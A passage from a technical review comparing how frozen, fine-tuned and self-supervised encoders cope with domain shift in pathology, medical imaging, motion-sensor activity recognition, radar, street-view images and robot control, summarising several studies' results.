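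Newer encoders such as UNI and Virchow held up somewhat better than older ones at 67% and 83%, although the hospital was generally easier to identify from their features. A strong hospital signature therefore doesn't by itself determine how much a head will rely on it. The disease may also be easier to identify from the newer features.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, repeated the test on whole slides. They froze six encoders and trained a small network to combine the features of all the patches on a slide into one diagnosis. They set the strength of the association between diagnosis and hospital using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Kömen and colleagues' 83% split has a V of 0.67. The test slides always had a V of 0, so a network that used only the hospital would score 50%.

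Accuracy fell as V rose. Averaged over the whole range of V and four datasets, it was 85.0% for CONCH and 67.3% for KAIKO, using the same method of combining patches. Judging by neighbours, CONCH and another encoder, KEEP, had the features least dominated by the hospital. Both learned from images paired with text, while the other four learned from images alone, so this result doesn't support leaving out human descriptions. An encoder that looks robust by this measure can still give poor diagnoses, as KEEP averaged only 54.8% on Camelyon16, below KAIKO's 61.6%.

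The hospital signature is hard to remove afterwards. De Jong and colleagues argue that the directions in feature space that encode the hospital probably overlap with those that encode disease, so deleting one damages the other. Carretero and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They applied ComBat, a standard correction that estimates and removes each hospital's shift and scaling of the features. It lowered the average score in 34 of 48 combinations of encoder, dataset and method, and raised it in the other 14.

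Changing the encoder has worked better, at least as measured by the robustness index. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further contrastive training raised the PathoROB index of every encoder tested by 0.048 to 0.366, with many ending near 0.9. Neighbours' agreement on tissue class changed comparatively little. More varied labelled data can also help. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, models generalised better to new stains and scanners when the training set included a few slides with varied staining.

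However, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) found in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* that twelve pathology encoders consistently beat ordinary convolutional networks, both under eleven kinds of image disturbance and on test data chosen to differ from the training data. This supports using pathology encoders but doesn't show why they do better, because they differ from the convolutional networks in size and training data as well as in method.

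### Eight methods on eleven medical datasets

Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*, compared BYOL with seven other self-supervised methods on 11 datasets, including tissue slides, chest X-rays, retina photographs and CT scans. They trained a 50-layer convolutional network on each dataset without labels, froze it and fitted a linear head.

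MoCo v3 had the highest accuracy on five datasets, with BYOL and SimCLR close behind. Self-supervised learning beat supervised training from scratch on 7 of the 11 datasets, which is respectable for frozen encoders. However, the test images came from the same dataset as the training images, so these results don't measure performance under domain shift.

The benchmark also compares self-supervised training that starts from random weights with training that starts from ImageNet weights. Starting from ImageNet weights consistently raised accuracy, most of all for BYOL and DINO, and the gain was especially large when the head had few labels. With all the labels, BYOL started from ImageNet weights was slightly more accurate than the other methods.

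Training the ImageNet weights with or without labels made no clear difference. The average gap was 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.70. ImageNet photographs look nothing like CT scans, so close similarity between pre-training and test images can't explain the benefit of starting from ImageNet weights. ImageNet's larger size probably matters more. Combining datasets helped only when they were alike. Pre-training on three sets of organ scans together beat pre-training on each alone, but mixing scans with X-rays and tissue slides brought no significant gain.

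To test transfer, Bundele and colleagues pre-trained an encoder on one dataset and fitted new heads on each of the other ten, usually for a different task. Because the heads are trained on the target data, this design measures how widely useful the features are but can't show whether a diagnostic classifier trained at one hospital would work at another.

### Motion sensors from six datasets

A phone in a pocket records different movements from a phone at the waist, even when both owners are walking. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *On the Components That Enable Robust Generalization in HAR Models*, tested how well networks recognise activities across such differences, using six datasets of phone recordings. They trained on five and tested on the sixth, holding out each in turn.

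The comparison isolates the effect of the starting weights unusually well. One set of networks started from random weights, while the other was first pretrained without labels on the same five source datasets, using a contrastive method that matches a recording with its frequency spectrum. All weights in both sets were then trained on the source labels, so no encoder stayed frozen. These are the average target accuracies with ordinary training.

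| Network | Random start | Self-supervised start |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-PFF | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| ResNet-SE-5 | 67.7% | 69.6% |
| TS2Vec | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| IMU-Transformer | 57.4% | 60.8% |
| Average | 65.7% | 66.8% |

Napoli and Borin report an average gain of almost 2 points from pre-training, but this includes networks trained with two special methods for domain shift, one of which lowered accuracy and left more room for improvement. With ordinary training, the gain was 1.1 points. The transformer improved most, TS2Vec got slightly worse, and the best network trained from scratch tied with the best pre-trained one.

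Pre-training did not use the target dataset, so overlap cannot explain the gain. It also used no extra recordings, though it added 10,000 training steps. This leaves a small benefit from the starting weights, which is consistent with both the view that label-free learning gives more robust features and the view that pre-training helps with unfamiliar inputs. Choosing between these views would require separating changes of device and position from changes in how often each activity occurs. Napoli and Borin also do not report source accuracies, so the gain may reflect a generally better network rather than extra robustness.

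### Radar recordings

Radar can detect falls without a camera. It measures how fast parts of the body move towards or away from the sensor, and researchers turn these measurements into an image of speed against time. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-Supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift in Radar Micro-Doppler*, Chelouche, Dobias and colleagues (2026) used such images to compare DINOv3 with a vision transformer of similar size pre-trained on ImageNet labels. Both had learned only from ordinary photographs.

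They tested three shifts: from younger to older people, from walking towards or away from the radar to walking across it, and from one dataset to another with a different radar, site and group of people. Besides freezing and full fine-tuning, they tried light adaptation, which changes each weight matrix only in a limited way. The new matrix is

W = W₀ + sBA

where W₀ stays fixed, s is a constant, and B and A are thin matrices that training can change. A square matrix with 384 rows has 147,456 weights, but with a thickness of 8, B and A have only 6,144 between them. Their preferred version, PiSSA, begins with B and A set to the strongest directions of the pre-trained matrix, so that training adjusts those first. It trains about 3% of the model's weights.

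For every accuracy in the table, the researchers froze the encoder after any training on the source domain, then trained a new head on ten labelled target examples per class.

| Encoder and training on the source | New age group | New direction | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-trained, frozen | 66.3% | 29.3% | 55.3% |
| DINOv3, frozen | 64.7% | 38.2% | 63.9% |
| DINOv3, full fine-tuning | 82.1% | 81.4% | 30.9% |
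| Label-trained, PiSSA | not reported | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| DINOv3, PiSSA | 77.5% | 83.6% | 66.9% |

Replacing the label-trained encoder with DINOv3 added 8.5 points on the new dataset, averaged over PiSSA and an older form of light adaptation. With both encoders frozen, the gain was 8.7 points. On the new age group, however, frozen DINOv3 did slightly worse than the frozen label-trained encoder.

Whether freezing helped depended on the shift. Full fine-tuning on the source more than halved DINOv3's accuracy on the new dataset, much as Kumar and colleagues' account of damaged features would predict. But it more than doubled accuracy on the new direction, where the radar and the people stayed the same, so what the encoder learned from the source recordings was still useful.

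These results favour the view that label-free features keep more usable information. Direct overlap with the pretraining data is unlikely to explain them, because neither encoder was pretrained on radar images. But DINOv3 also learned from far more photographs, and the study has no network trained from scratch, so the 8.5 points can't be credited to the absence of labels alone.

Heads trained on the source again transferred poorly. With them, no method beat the 29.4% that comes from always guessing the most common activity in the new dataset. On the new direction, the best source-trained head reached 47.2%, compared with 83.6% for the best target-trained head.

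### Street views and further training without labels

When an encoder's pre-training photographs look unlike the images in a new task, further training on unlabelled local images seems a natural remedy. Tang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tried this with Google Street View images in *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research*. They started with a small vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet with DINO and trained it further, again with DINO, on a million randomly chosen street views. They then used at least a few thousand labelled images for each of four tasks.

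The table shows balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, before and after the extra training.

| Task | Frozen, before | Frozen, after | Fine-tuned, before | Fine-tuned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street lights | 78.6% | 75.4% | 80.8% | 81.5% |
| Housing | 51.9% | 48.5% | 74.2% | 77.9% |
| Greenery | 69.5% | 67.3% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| Pavements | 69.8% | 68.3% | 86.1% | 86.6% |

On all four tasks, the extra training lowered the frozen encoder's score and raised the fine-tuned encoder's. Tang and colleagues suggest that the encoder picked up cues such as backgrounds and regional differences, which fine-tuning can correct but training only a new head can't. Checkpoints from slightly later in training did even worse. Remote areas were over-represented among the million images, whereas ImageNet is a curated collection in which most pictures centre on an object.

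This result fits poorly with a simple version of the overlap view, since pre-training on images much closer to the task made the frozen features less useful. It is consistent with the idea that further pre-training changes which cues an encoder records, though the researchers did not test individual cues. They also split the labelled images at random, so the training and test sets came from the same places. The study shows how label-free training on raw local images affects frozen features, but not how those features would perform in a new city.

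### Robot control

Robotics offers a more direct comparison between frozen encoders and training from scratch. In *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) tested three frozen encoders on 17 tasks, most of them simulated. PVR was trained on ImageNet with MoCo-v2, MVP was trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures of people handling objects, and R3M was trained on first-person videos with descriptions. They compared these encoders with a small convolutional network of four to six layers, trained from scratch on the task with randomly shifted images.

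The small network was competitive on most tasks. Trained to imitate 100 recorded demonstrations, it turned a pen with a simulated hand in 74.8% of attempts, compared with 81.3% for the best frozen encoder, and moved a ball in 51.4%, compared with 47.5%. Without the random shifts, it scored only 22.0% and 16.9%, so a weaker baseline would have made pre-training look far better. On a real robot, it did worse at reaching (85% against 90%) and better at picking up objects (55% against 35%), but each of these figures comes from only 40 trials.

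To test domain shift, Hansen and colleagues trained controllers in unchanged simulated scenes, then tested them with altered colours or a moving video in the background. Two versions of the network trained from scratch had extra augmentation, either random colour changes or blending with unrelated pictures. The scores below are average returns, and higher is better.

| Change in the scene | From scratch, colour changes | From scratch, blended pictures | Best frozen encoder |
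|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 53.1 | 39.3 | 37.2 |
| Video background | 33.0 | 46.6 | 9.2 |

Each augmentation helped most with the shift it resembled. PVR, a frozen encoder pre-trained with colour changes, was more robust than MVP and R3M, two frozen encoders pre-trained without them. MVP and R3M were no more robust than a network trained from scratch with random-shift augmentation alone. Adding colour changes later, while training the controller on a frozen encoder, helped little.

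These results count against the broad claim that pre-training helps with unfamiliar input, since new colours and backgrounds are input of that kind. They fit better with the account in which augmentations determine what an encoder ignores. But the networks also differ in size, architecture and training images, and the design can't separate these possible causes.

Hansen and colleagues suspect that the photographs and videos used to train the encoders were too unlike the simulated scenes, which is close to the overlap view. The fine-tuning results partly support this explanation. On the simulated hand tasks, fine-tuning with random shifts raised R3M's success rate from 64.0% to 80.5% and PVR's from 52.9% to 65.0%, compared with 63.1% for training from scratch. But it lowered MVP's from 44.0% to 31.1%.

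Later tests also found frozen encoders unreliable in new surroundings. In 2023, *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* compared 15 pre-trained models under changes in lighting and texture, and with distracting objects added. Encoders designed for robots did not necessarily work well even under subtle changes. Among vision transformers, how well a model separated objects from their surroundings was a good predictor of robustness, and this ability had emerged without specific training. A controller that can pick out the object can rely less on the background and lighting.

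*Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024) tested a real robot on new combinations of familiar things, such as a known object and a known table surface that it had never seen together. Controllers built on frozen R3M did poorly, and those built on VC-1, another frozen encoder, never completed the task. Training the whole network worked better, but that network also learned from earlier robot recordings, so its advantage may come from the extra data as much as from training the encoder.
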